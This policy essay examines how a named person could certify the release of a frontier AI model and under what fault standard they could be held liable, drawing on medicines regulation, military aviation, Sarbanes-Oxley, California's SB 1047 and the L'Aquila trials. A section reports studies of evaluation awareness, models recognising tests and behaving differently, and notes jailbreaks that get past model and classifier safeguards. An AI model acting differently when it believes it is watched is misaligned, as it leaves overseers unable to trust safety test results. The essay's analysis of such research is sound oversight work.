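
One feature of the bill might have improved the standard over time. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A developer with an unusually weak protocol would have been at a disadvantage. But if every company had overlooked the same risk, the comparison wouldn't have revealed it.

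### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests of whether a model refuses to help with weapons, and it refuses every time. Suppose also that the tests are independent and representative, meaning drawn at random from the requests the model will receive in use. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even smaller. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of tests when none fail.

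If tests rule out only failure rates above 0.1%, a billion uses could still bring up to a million failures. The real number could be much smaller, or even zero. Most failures would also harm nobody, since few people who ask about weapons have both the intention and the means to make one. Still, to have the same confidence that a billion uses would bring no more than one failure on average, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

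If a further safeguard, such as a separate classifier, caught 99% of the model's failures, the upper limit would fall from a million to 10,000. This assumes the classifier is equally good at catching failures that attackers cause deliberately, but a skilled attacker looks for wording that gets past both the model and the classifier.

Real tests rarely meet the two assumptions either. If the 3,000 tests are really 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the developer has only 30 independent results. The upper bound rises to about 9.5%, or 95 million failures in a billion uses.

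Tests also put no limit on how often a model fails in uses they don't cover. Suppose 1% of real use consists of long autonomous tasks with access to a company's computer systems, and none of the tests resemble them. The upper bound for all uses then rises to about 1.1%, or 11 million failures. Up to 10 million of those could occur in these long tasks, where a failure might do the most harm. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would barely lower the bound.

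Deliberate misuse is even harder to sample. A jailbreak, wording that defeats a model's safeguards, might appear in none of 3,000 random requests and then work almost every time once someone posts it online.

Under Annex 16, samples of an imported medicine must be fully representative of the batch. If the manufacturer takes them abroad before shipping, it must justify this with a study comparing them with samples taken after arrival. An AI developer can't sample a new model's future use. It can at best predict that use from what people did with earlier models.

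### Models that consider whether they are under test

Unlike a tablet, which dissolves at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, a frontier model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

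The 96% figure does not measure how many test results are wrong, because a model can consider the possibility that it is under test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it would anywhere else. If, in a worst case, a model behaved as it would in real use in only 4% of its tests, only 120 of the 3,000 clean results would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%.

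It is harder to establish how often awareness changes what a model does. Anthropic examines this with tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A signer would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to decide how far to discount the results.

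In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the reverse of the obvious worry that models behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results substantially in opposite directions.

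This is only partly reassuring for a signer. If tests always made models look safer than they are, the signer could allow a safety margin, as an engineer does with a gauge that reads low. Choosing a margin is much harder when the size and direction of the error depend on what the model takes the test to be about. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

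Better tests would narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that traditional alignment evaluations produced signs of evaluation awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real use did. Simulated deployments, which imitate the conditions of real use, came much closer to the real rate. AISI has compared its own tests with records of its staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. One reason, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), is that a model that acts on its awareness of being tested "could invalidate the relationship between evaluation and deployment".

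A release certificate could use this work by requiring the developer to publish the rate of awareness signals in its tests beside the rate in ordinary use of a comparable model. The signer could vouch for both numbers. A large difference would suggest that the tests may be a poor guide to the model's behavior in ordinary use. A small difference would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the model behaves the same way in both settings.

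### A new product or another copy

Each batch of a medicine is meant to be a copy of a product the regulator has already approved. A new frontier model is a new product, so its release is closer to a medicine's first marketing authorisation than to the release of a batch.

The two decisions are similar in their evidence as well as their novelty. Under long-standing international guidance, about 1,500 people can be expected to have taken a medicine before it is authorised for long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition. By the rule of three, if none of them had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 500. Knowing this, regulators approve the medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks on the available evidence, and they require the company to watch for rare harms afterwards.

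Public authorities make that decision, not the manufacturer's employees. In the EU, experts from the national regulators assess the evidence for many new medicines together, and the European Commission grants the authorisation. The directive requires the company to have qualified experts write and sign the detailed summaries of its data before submitting them. These experts vouch only for their account of the evidence, and the authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. Approval doesn't release the company from civil or criminal liability.

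Medicines law thus requires named experts to sign summaries before the regulator decides whether to authorise a medicine, and a Qualified Person to certify each batch afterwards. An AI law that copied only the Qualified Person would leave out the regulator's decision, on which that role depends, so an employee of the developer would have to make it. That employee would be weighing public safety against a product on which their employer's revenue depends, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone else.

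Handing certification to a public authority raises two difficulties, the first of which is speed. European law allows a regulator up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Frontier developers replace their models so quickly that a model could be out of date by the end of a 210-day review. Slower releases might still be justified, but the delay would be a much greater drawback than it is for a medicine that will stay on sale for 20 years.

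The other difficulty is that many releases are updates, and a full review of each one would be wasteful if little had changed. Regulators handle changes to medicines with lighter procedures. But a small change in training can have unintended effects, so a version number is weak evidence of similarity. The share of transcripts in which awareness affected a choice rose by eight percentage points between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A sensible rule would follow Annex 16's approach to biological medicines and require the developer to show that a change had no important effect before relying on earlier results.

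A named person could certify some facts about a release in much the same way as a Qualified Person certifies a batch of medicine. Once a developer has finished testing a model, it runs many copies of the same file, and an engineer can confirm with a short calculation that a copy is identical to the version tested. The engineer can also confirm that the safeguards used in testing are switched on for customers. Certifying these facts would catch mistakes such as a release team launching a later version that nobody had assessed, but it would not show whether the tested version was safe.

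### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would have outside assessors make a judgment much like a medicines regulator's. The standard for the lead partner's signed opinion is acceptable risk mitigation, which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

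Nobody could certify the answer as a fact. Suppose an assessor expects a model to produce $50 billion of benefits, and the only catastrophe under consideration would cost $1 trillion. If "outweigh" means a simple comparison of expected values, the mitigation is acceptable as long as the chance of the catastrophe is below 5%. Now suppose the developer uses a sales forecast to persuade the assessor that the benefits will reach $100 billion. Nothing about the model or its safeguards has changed, but the acceptable chance doubles to 10%, which helps the developer as much as halving the risk would.

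The definition of acceptable mitigation also counts small benefits but not small harms. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Smaller harms don't count, however many there are. Benefits have no such minimum, so saving a million office workers an hour each could count, while a thousand separate frauds could not.

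A medicines regulator also weighs benefits against risks, but its task is easier because clinical trials measure both in the same patients, and the people who take a medicine usually get the benefit and bear most of the risk. A frontier model might benefit its developer and paying customers while helping to cause a pandemic that kills people who never used it. How much risk to impose on one group for the benefit of another is a political question, and technical knowledge of AI gives an assessor no special authority to answer it.

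An assessor could still sign an honest opinion. With the first set of figures, they wouldn't need to know whether the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, because both are far below 5%. But the test is so loose that a careful assessor who believed the chance was 3% could also approve, and few members of the public would regard a 3% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe as acceptable. The opinion would be much more useful if the assessor had to publish the estimated benefits, the range of probabilities and the point at which the conclusion would change, because readers could then see whether they agreed with the trade-off.

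The bill does set a standard beforehand for an assessor's methods. To get a licence, an assessor would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of it adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. A partner could therefore certify with some confidence that the firm had applied government-approved methods, but the final weighing would still be a judgment about risk.

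### Risk to life in British military aviation

British military aviation holds named individuals accountable for risk judgments that no specification fully covers. Detailed standards govern the design of an aircraft, and a formal release document sets the limits within which crews may fly it. But no standard settles whether a particular squadron should practise low flying at night when half its instructors are away, so an officer called a duty holder decides.

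The system followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had argued in a safety case that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying.

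There are duty holders at three levels. A delivery duty holder is typically the commander of an air station, an operating duty holder is a more senior commander, and the senior duty holder is the head of the service, such as the Chief of the Air Staff. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from flying under their command. Specialists identify what could go wrong and estimate how likely it is and how many people it could kill. The duty holder must then be satisfied that each risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A duty holder who can't accept a risk can stop the flying or refer the decision to the next level.

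The duty to keep reducing risk is stricter in one way than the FRONTIER Act's test. Suppose a model's expected benefits far exceed its catastrophic risk, and two more weeks of work on its classifiers would halve that risk. The model would already pass the Act's test, but a duty holder would have to ask whether a two-week delay was grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and would probably have to wait. Anthropic's chief executive made the kind of decision a duty holder has to make when he delayed a model in November because its classifiers fell short.

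A signer can also show that they have done this properly by recording which further safeguards they considered, what each would have cost and why they rejected it. An investigator can compare the record with what other developers were doing at the time. The signer can know that the record is honest and complete even though they can't know that the model is safe, so this kind of certificate meets the fairness part of the objection.

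The comparison has limits. Aviation duty holders have decades of accident and near-miss records, and an independent regulator sets the rules and inspects the duty holders. The people at risk are mostly the crew, the passengers and anyone beneath the flight path. Duty holders remain accountable for as long as the flying continues, and they can ground an aircraft the same day if a crack appears in a wing. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

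Britain's workplace safety regulator also suggests that the highest tolerable annual risk of death is roughly one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk for society's benefit. A duty holder therefore starts from public guidance on how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act's definition contains no such ceiling. Without one, a signer judging frontier models would have to decide how much risk the public should bear, as well as whether a particular model exceeded it.

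## What would make the signer liable

A law on release certificates needs a fault standard, a rule on what someone must prove about the signer's knowledge or care before a penalty or damages can follow. Harm alone does not show that the signer was at fault, because someone may use a model in an attack even though the signer studied the evidence carefully and approved it honestly. A signer may also approve a model without opening the file, and no harm may result.

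### Four fault standards

Existing laws use four main standards, listed here from the hardest to prove to the easiest.

| Fault standard | What a prosecutor, regulator or claimant must prove | Defence left to the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The certificate was false on a point that mattered, and the signer knew it | An honest belief that it was true, however careless |
| Recklessness | The signer was aware of a serious risk that the certificate was false and signed anyway, without good reason | Not having seen the risk, or having had a good reason to take it |
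| Failure to take reasonable steps | A competent person in the same post would have taken a step that the signer left out | Having done what a competent person would have done, which can include relying on trustworthy staff |
| Liability without fault | The certificate was false, or the model caused harm, depending on the law's wording | Only that the certificate was true, or that the harm had another cause |

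The fault standard is separate from how strong the proof must be. In a criminal trial the prosecutor must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claimants need only show that their version is more likely than not to be true. A claimant seeking damages must usually also prove that the signer's failing caused the loss.

American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule, known as wilful blindness, stops an executive from escaping liability by telling staff not to send bad news.

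### One release under each standard

Suppose a law requires Ellen Marsh, a developer's head of safety, to sign a release certificate. In it, she states that the model refused 99% of 2,000 test requests for help with cyberattacks and that, in her judgment, the remaining risk of a serious attack is acceptable.

Marsh reads all 140 pages of the test report. A table near the end shows that 600 of the tests ran out of time before the model had finished. All 600 were long tasks in which the model was meant to work by itself for hours, and the testers had counted every one as a refusal. Marsh sees the table but misses what it means, and signs. The model refused 1,380 of the 1,400 requests that ran to the end, which is still close to 99%, but the company has no evidence about long tasks. Four months later, criminals use the model for a long task and shut down a hospital group's computers for a week.

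If the law punishes only statements the signer knew were false, Marsh is not liable, because she believed both sentences. A prosecutor would need evidence such as a message from an engineer, sent before she signed, explaining how the testers had counted the time-outs.

The signer was reckless if she saw a risk and signed anyway, for example if she wrote "600 time-outs?" beside the table and then asked no one about it. Without such a note she has a defence, but it could fail. In securities cases, American courts also find recklessness when a danger was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. The 600 time-outs might meet that standard, since they were nearly a third of the tests.

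Under a reasonable-steps standard, it no longer matters whether Marsh noticed the unfinished tests. Expert witnesses would argue over whether a competent head of safety would have asked about them. Marsh could say that two colleagues had reviewed the report and neither had raised the issue. The case could go either way, since AI developers have no settled practice for reading such reports. If the hospitals sued her, they would also have to show that asking would have led to proper tests, that those tests would have exposed the weakness, and that the company would then have fixed it or delayed the release.

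A law imposing liability without fault for false statements would make the signer liable, because her first sentence was false. Her opinion about the remaining risk was not a false statement, because she did hold that opinion. A law imposing liability for the attack itself would make her liable even if the tests had been flawless.

Some executives who certify accounts can already be liable without being at fault. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses and certain share profits if their company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the regulator had not accused Jenkins of taking part in the fraud. Taking back money without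 proof of fault is easier to justify than punishing without it, because the executive would not have earned the money on honest accounts.

### The quarrel over perjury in California

Early versions of California's SB 1047 required developers to certify under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, according to *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* by the industry group Chamber of Progress. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". About 140 AI start-ups also signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Midha (2024), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that developers would have to prove that nobody could use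 their model for any of the listed harms.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered both firms on 1 July 2024 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He argued mainly that perjury requires an intentional lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the Washington think tank Brookings, agreed. A Californian prosecutor has to show that the defendant wilfully stated something as true while knowing it was false. Prosecutors seldom charge perjury, and they win convictions even more rarely because intent is hard to prove.

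Wiener and Brookings were right about the claim that started the dispute. Under the law, someone in Marsh's position, who missed a flaw in a report, would not have committed perjury.

The critics had a better argument about what officers would have to swear to. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asked in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* how a team could declare, under penalty of perjury, what harms a model might cause when leading researchers were not sure. a16z (2024) accepted in a letter of 2 August that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but said officers would still have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them. Their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificate less informative.

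Some of Ng's warnings went too far. An officer who left out a disaster because it seemed too unlikely to mention would not have knowingly lied. Ng also feared that a jury might decide years later that a developer's safeguards had not been "reasonable", but that question concerned the bill's civil duties. A perjury trial would have depended on what the signer believed. Ng accepted this when he suggested that developers could rely on experts to show they had no intent to lie.

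But the worry about uncertainty has a stronger basis in California law than Wiener acknowledged in his letter. Under section 125 of the state's Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true counts as a known falsehood. An officer who swore that a model "cannot help anyone build a weapon" would have run some risk, although the state's standard jury instructions protect a person who actually believed the statement. Officers could have avoided most of that risk through careful wording. For example, they would have run almost no risk by swearing that the model had given no useful help in the company's tests, and that nobody knew how well those tests predicted real use.

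It would not have removed the fear of being charged. Brookings noted the concern that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against a developer, and even a defendant who wins spends years and a lot of money on the case. A state Senate committee estimated that extra imprisonment would cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars, as quoted in *Block SB 1047* on the critical blog From the New World. Analysts routinely produce such figures when a bill widens a crime, so the estimate is weak evidence that anyone expected to jail AI executives.

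Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. An Assembly committee approved the amended bill 11 to 3 on 15 August, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, prepared for one of the bill's sponsors, that the changes responded to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. The certifications became "statements of compliance", covered by existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. The bill's supporters still said that opponents had misdescribed the perjury penalty, and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough.

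The supporters thus gave up the penalty mainly for political reasons, without conceding the legal argument. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because convictions were so rare. The change also did not address the critics' better argument, because officers still had to assess the same uncertain harms.

### Two decades of certified accounts in America

Sarbanes-Oxley requires two certificates with different fault standards. Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief certify that they have reviewed each report, vouch for the facts in it, and certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces this in civil proceedings. Section 906 makes it a crime for an executive to knowingly certify a false report, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $1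 million fine, rising to 20 years and $5 million if the act was wilful. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argued for extending criminal liability to recklessness, but Congress has not done so.

The best-known test of section 906 was the trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and one, Weston Smith, admitted certifying false accounts. In June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted Scrushy on every count. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported that the certification charge was one of about three dozen. Lawyers told the paper that this charge, like the rest of the case, depended on whether Scrushy knew of the fraud.

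A certificate is meant to stop a chief executive from blaming the finance department. Scrushy's acquittal shows that requiring proof of knowledge leaves that defence open, because a signature doesn't prove that the signer knew the certificate was false. The standard of proof also mattered. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' civil suit, which required less proof than the criminal trial, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and awarded the company about $2.9 billion.

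Prosecutions stayed rare. Four years after the act passed, Madigan's *SOX* counted just a handful of cases in court. In civil cases, the SEC does not need to prove a lie. In *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg argue that the section 302 rule covers negligence as well as intentional wrongdoing. Yet they found that the SEC had never brought a case based only on a negligent certification, and had apparently brought just one based only on a knowingly false certification.

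From 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions that alleged a false certification, although it filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years alone. The certification charge was usually added to a fraud case, and the defendants mostly ran small companies. Similarly, even if an AI law made signers liable for negligence, prosecutors might bring cases only when they had evidence of fraud.

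There may have been few prosecutions because the certificates worked and executives stopped signing false accounts. Accounting research gives this limited support. Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies reported more cautiously after the act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that manipulation through accounting estimates fell after 2002, but companies did more to flatter their results through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Both studies compare the years before and after a law that also created a new audit regulator and required tests of internal controls, so neither can isolate the effect of the signatures.

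A cleaner test came in the summer of 2002, when the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors barely reacted, whether or not a company's executives had certified on time. Hirtle (2006) found a small rise in the share prices of certifying banks, whose finances are harder for outsiders to judge. The same is true of frontier models, so the result for banks may be more relevant to AI. But both studies measured only what investors believed at the time, so they don't show whether the accounts became more accurate.

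### Reasonable steps in British finance

Britain adopted a stricter fault standard for the people who run its banks after a financial crisis in which senior bankers could often say they did not know what was happening below them. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers regime, each senior manager has had a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager by proving that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

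Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably. The government dropped that reversal of the burden of proof in 2016, so the regulator now has to show what the manager should have done. It has said it will judge managers by what a competent person would have done at the time, without hindsight. A separate criminal offence covers decisions that cause a bank to fail. It carries up to seven years in prison, but the manager must have been aware of the risk and fallen far below the expected standard.

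The case closest to a model release began in April 2018, when TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. Many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The regulator did not need to show that Abarca knew the platform would fail. A regulator could bring a similar case against Marsh for relying on a test report without asking about the unfinished tests.

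Such cases are unusual. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in finance, opened 34 investigations in the regime's early years and brought one successful action. Activity has risen since. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA opened cases against 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, seven of them senior managers, including three chief executives.

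Other counts are hard to reconcile. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, reports from FCA data to March 2026 that less than 1% of new matters were cases against individuals alone. But according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026), individuals were the only targets in 6 of the 23 operations the FCA opened between June and December 2025. Neither figure shows how many of those individuals were senior managers whom the FCA suspected of failing to take reasonable steps.

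The law firm Browne Jacobson lists one prominent recent case, the 2025 fine on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for failing to deal openly and with integrity with the FCA. As in America, a regulator has a stronger case when an executive has not been candid than when the dispute is over what a busy executive should have checked.

#### When the failure comes from an AI system

British regulators have already had to consider what "reasonable steps" means when software makes the decisions. They declined to create a separate post for AI. The manager responsible for retail lending also answers for the AI used in it (Noon, 2026, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*).

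In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on an AI system that might harm customers. An example from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard shows why managers wanted it. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm believes there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally at fault, but calls the matter "arguable" under the present rules.

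The signer of a frontier model would be in a similar position but would have less evidence, because a developer cannot run a pilot to count catastrophes the way a bank can run one on its own customers' applications to count errors.

In April the FCA pointed to its 2024 statement on how the existing regime applies to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Mills Review, published in July, examined the future of AI in retail finance. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that nobody who responded to the review wanted to change who is accountable. The review said the strain arises when AI systems act within set limits and people only monitor them, because a manager would struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. It called for more guidance on reasonable steps.

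In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good practice and areas for improvement, and in November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In the second, it reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. After ten years of the regime, lawyers still disagree about what a careful manager must do before approving an AI system in a bank. A frontier AI law that borrowed the words "reasonable steps" would start with even less case law.

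### The L'Aquila trials

Italian prosecutors brought criminal charges against experts who had assessed a natural risk. Small earthquakes had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months when officials called a meeting of leading scientists there on 31 March 2009. The scientists concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely, but they could not rule one out. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

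Prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers with negligent manslaughter, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency. Many families in the region traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed inside because the experts had reassured them. In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutors had requested.

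An Italian judge convicted scientists after an earthquake because their analysis of the risk was superficial and the reassurance was causally linked to 29 of the deaths. Much of the world's press reported that they were jailed for failing to predict the earthquake, a description the judge expressly rejected. In release-certificate terms, the judge applied a reasonable-steps standard to a risk judgment, with prison as the penalty.

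In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists, judging them by the scientific knowledge of the time. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. Seismologists could have corrected this the same day, since it takes about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.

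The final result is more sensible than the first verdict, and it suggests when a frontier AI law might hold a signer liable. The scientists had given an uncertain opinion that fitted the evidence. De Bernardinis had reassured the public with a claim the science did not support, and a court could establish this without considering what happened afterward. An AI executive who certifies that a risk appears low and explains what the tests left out resembles the scientists, while one who tells customers that a model is safe because it passed tests that never covered the danger is closer to De Bernardinis.

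Although the scientists won on appeal, they had spent two years facing a six-year sentence, and the case lasted more than five years. No one would have been tried if the earthquake had not happened, even though the television interview would have been just as wrong.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

Psychologists have good evidence that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had read a particular ending rated it more likely than those who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

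Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of hindsight on legal judgments. Volunteers judged whether a city should pay for a flood precaution, under a rule that it was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those judging beforehand, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of those told that a flood had followed found the city negligent for going without it. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

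Expert reviewers also tend to judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in real cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. Judges are sometimes less influenced by the outcome. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) found that knowing a search had found something made little difference to how American judges ruled on whether the police had good grounds for it.

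The table with 600 time-outs would therefore look like an obvious warning to anyone who had read about the hospitals. A knowledge standard would protect Marsh best, because a jury would need evidence of what she knew. She would be most exposed under a reasonable-steps standard, because the jury would have to judge whether a competent person would have asked about the time-outs, and hindsight distorts that judgment.

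A regulator could reduce the distortion by checking a random sample of certificates every year, including those for models that have caused no harm. It could also mix the signer's file, as it stood on the day of signing, with files from harmless releases and have experts review them without knowing which was which. Reviewers would recognise a famous incident, but they could judge most files fairly. California's legislators did the opposite. As Calvin explained, the August 2024 amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. This protected developers from penalties for harmless lapses, but it also meant that every penalty case would start with harm or a near miss.

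### Good faith as a defence

Legislators often answer these worries by protecting people who act in good faith. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, a developer reporting on a new model may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the required subjects. Section 4(e) exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The exception adds very little protection against charges of lying, since someone who knows that a statement is inaccurate can rarely claim good faith. It might cover a developer that rounds a figure, or keeps a description vague to avoid helping attackers. The exception matters more if "knowingly" applies only to inaccurate statements and not to false impressions, which the grammar allows. A developer could then break the law by accidentally misleading its readers, and would escape liability only if it had been both honest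 and reasonable. On that reading, section 4(e) imposes a reasonable-steps standard as well as a ban on lying.

The bill applies this rule to companies, but a legislature could easily copy it into a law on release certificates. The law's effect would then depend on whether it kept the word "reasonable". If it required only honesty, the signers least exposed to liability would be those who asked few questions, because someone who hasn't read the test report can sign without lying, and the certificate would show only that the developer had found someone willing to sign.

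Under both conditions, the signer must have a basis for the opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court took a similar approach to opinions in share offerings. It held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if it omits facts about how the speaker reached it, for example if a company declares a practice lawful without having asked a lawyer. Under the same approach, a signer would not be liable merely for being wrong about a model, but could be liable for hiding that the long tasks had never finished.

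Even so, the exception would not settle Marsh's case. She was honest, and the dispute would still be over whether a competent signer would have asked about the time-outs. A regulator could answer many such questions in advance by publishing a list of what every signer must check, including how the testers counted unfinished runs and which kinds of use they did not test. A signer who skipped a listed check could be fined even if no one had attacked a hospital. On matters outside the list, where no standard settles the answer, signers would be liable only for stating an opinion they did not hold or for leaving out evidence they knew weighed against their stated opinion.

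The protection would also need to end once the signer no longer honestly believes the certificate is accurate. If, a week after the release, an engineer told Marsh about the 600 tests, her certificate would still have been an honest mistake when she signed it. But a duty to correct it promptly would make her liable for failing to do so while the company could still restrict the model and the hospitals' computers were still working.

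## Power to refuse and the risk of scapegoating

A fair fault standard does little good if the law applies it to the wrong person. A company might choose a signer who never sees the worst test results, or who sees them but can't delay a launch, and leave that person to face prosecution after a disaster. Critics of personal liability often call this scapegoating. The term needs a narrow definition, because almost anyone who gets blamed can claim to be a scapegoat.

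A signer is a scapegoat if they are blamed for a harm they lacked the information or power to prevent, while the people who had that information or power escape. Ellen Marsh, the imaginary head of safety, certified a model without realising that 600 of its 2,000 tests had never finished. If the chief executive had told the testers to delete the unfinished tests from her copy of the report, and prosecutors then charged only Marsh, she would be a scapegoat. If she had understood that the tests were unfinished, could have delayed the release and signed anyway, she would deserve to share the blame with a chief executive who had pressed her to hurry.

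A signer may deserve part of the blame but take all of it because prosecutors have evidence against nobody else. The signer's penalty may be just, but the company learns that it can lose one employee and carry on as before.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a related pattern in accidents involving automated machines in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

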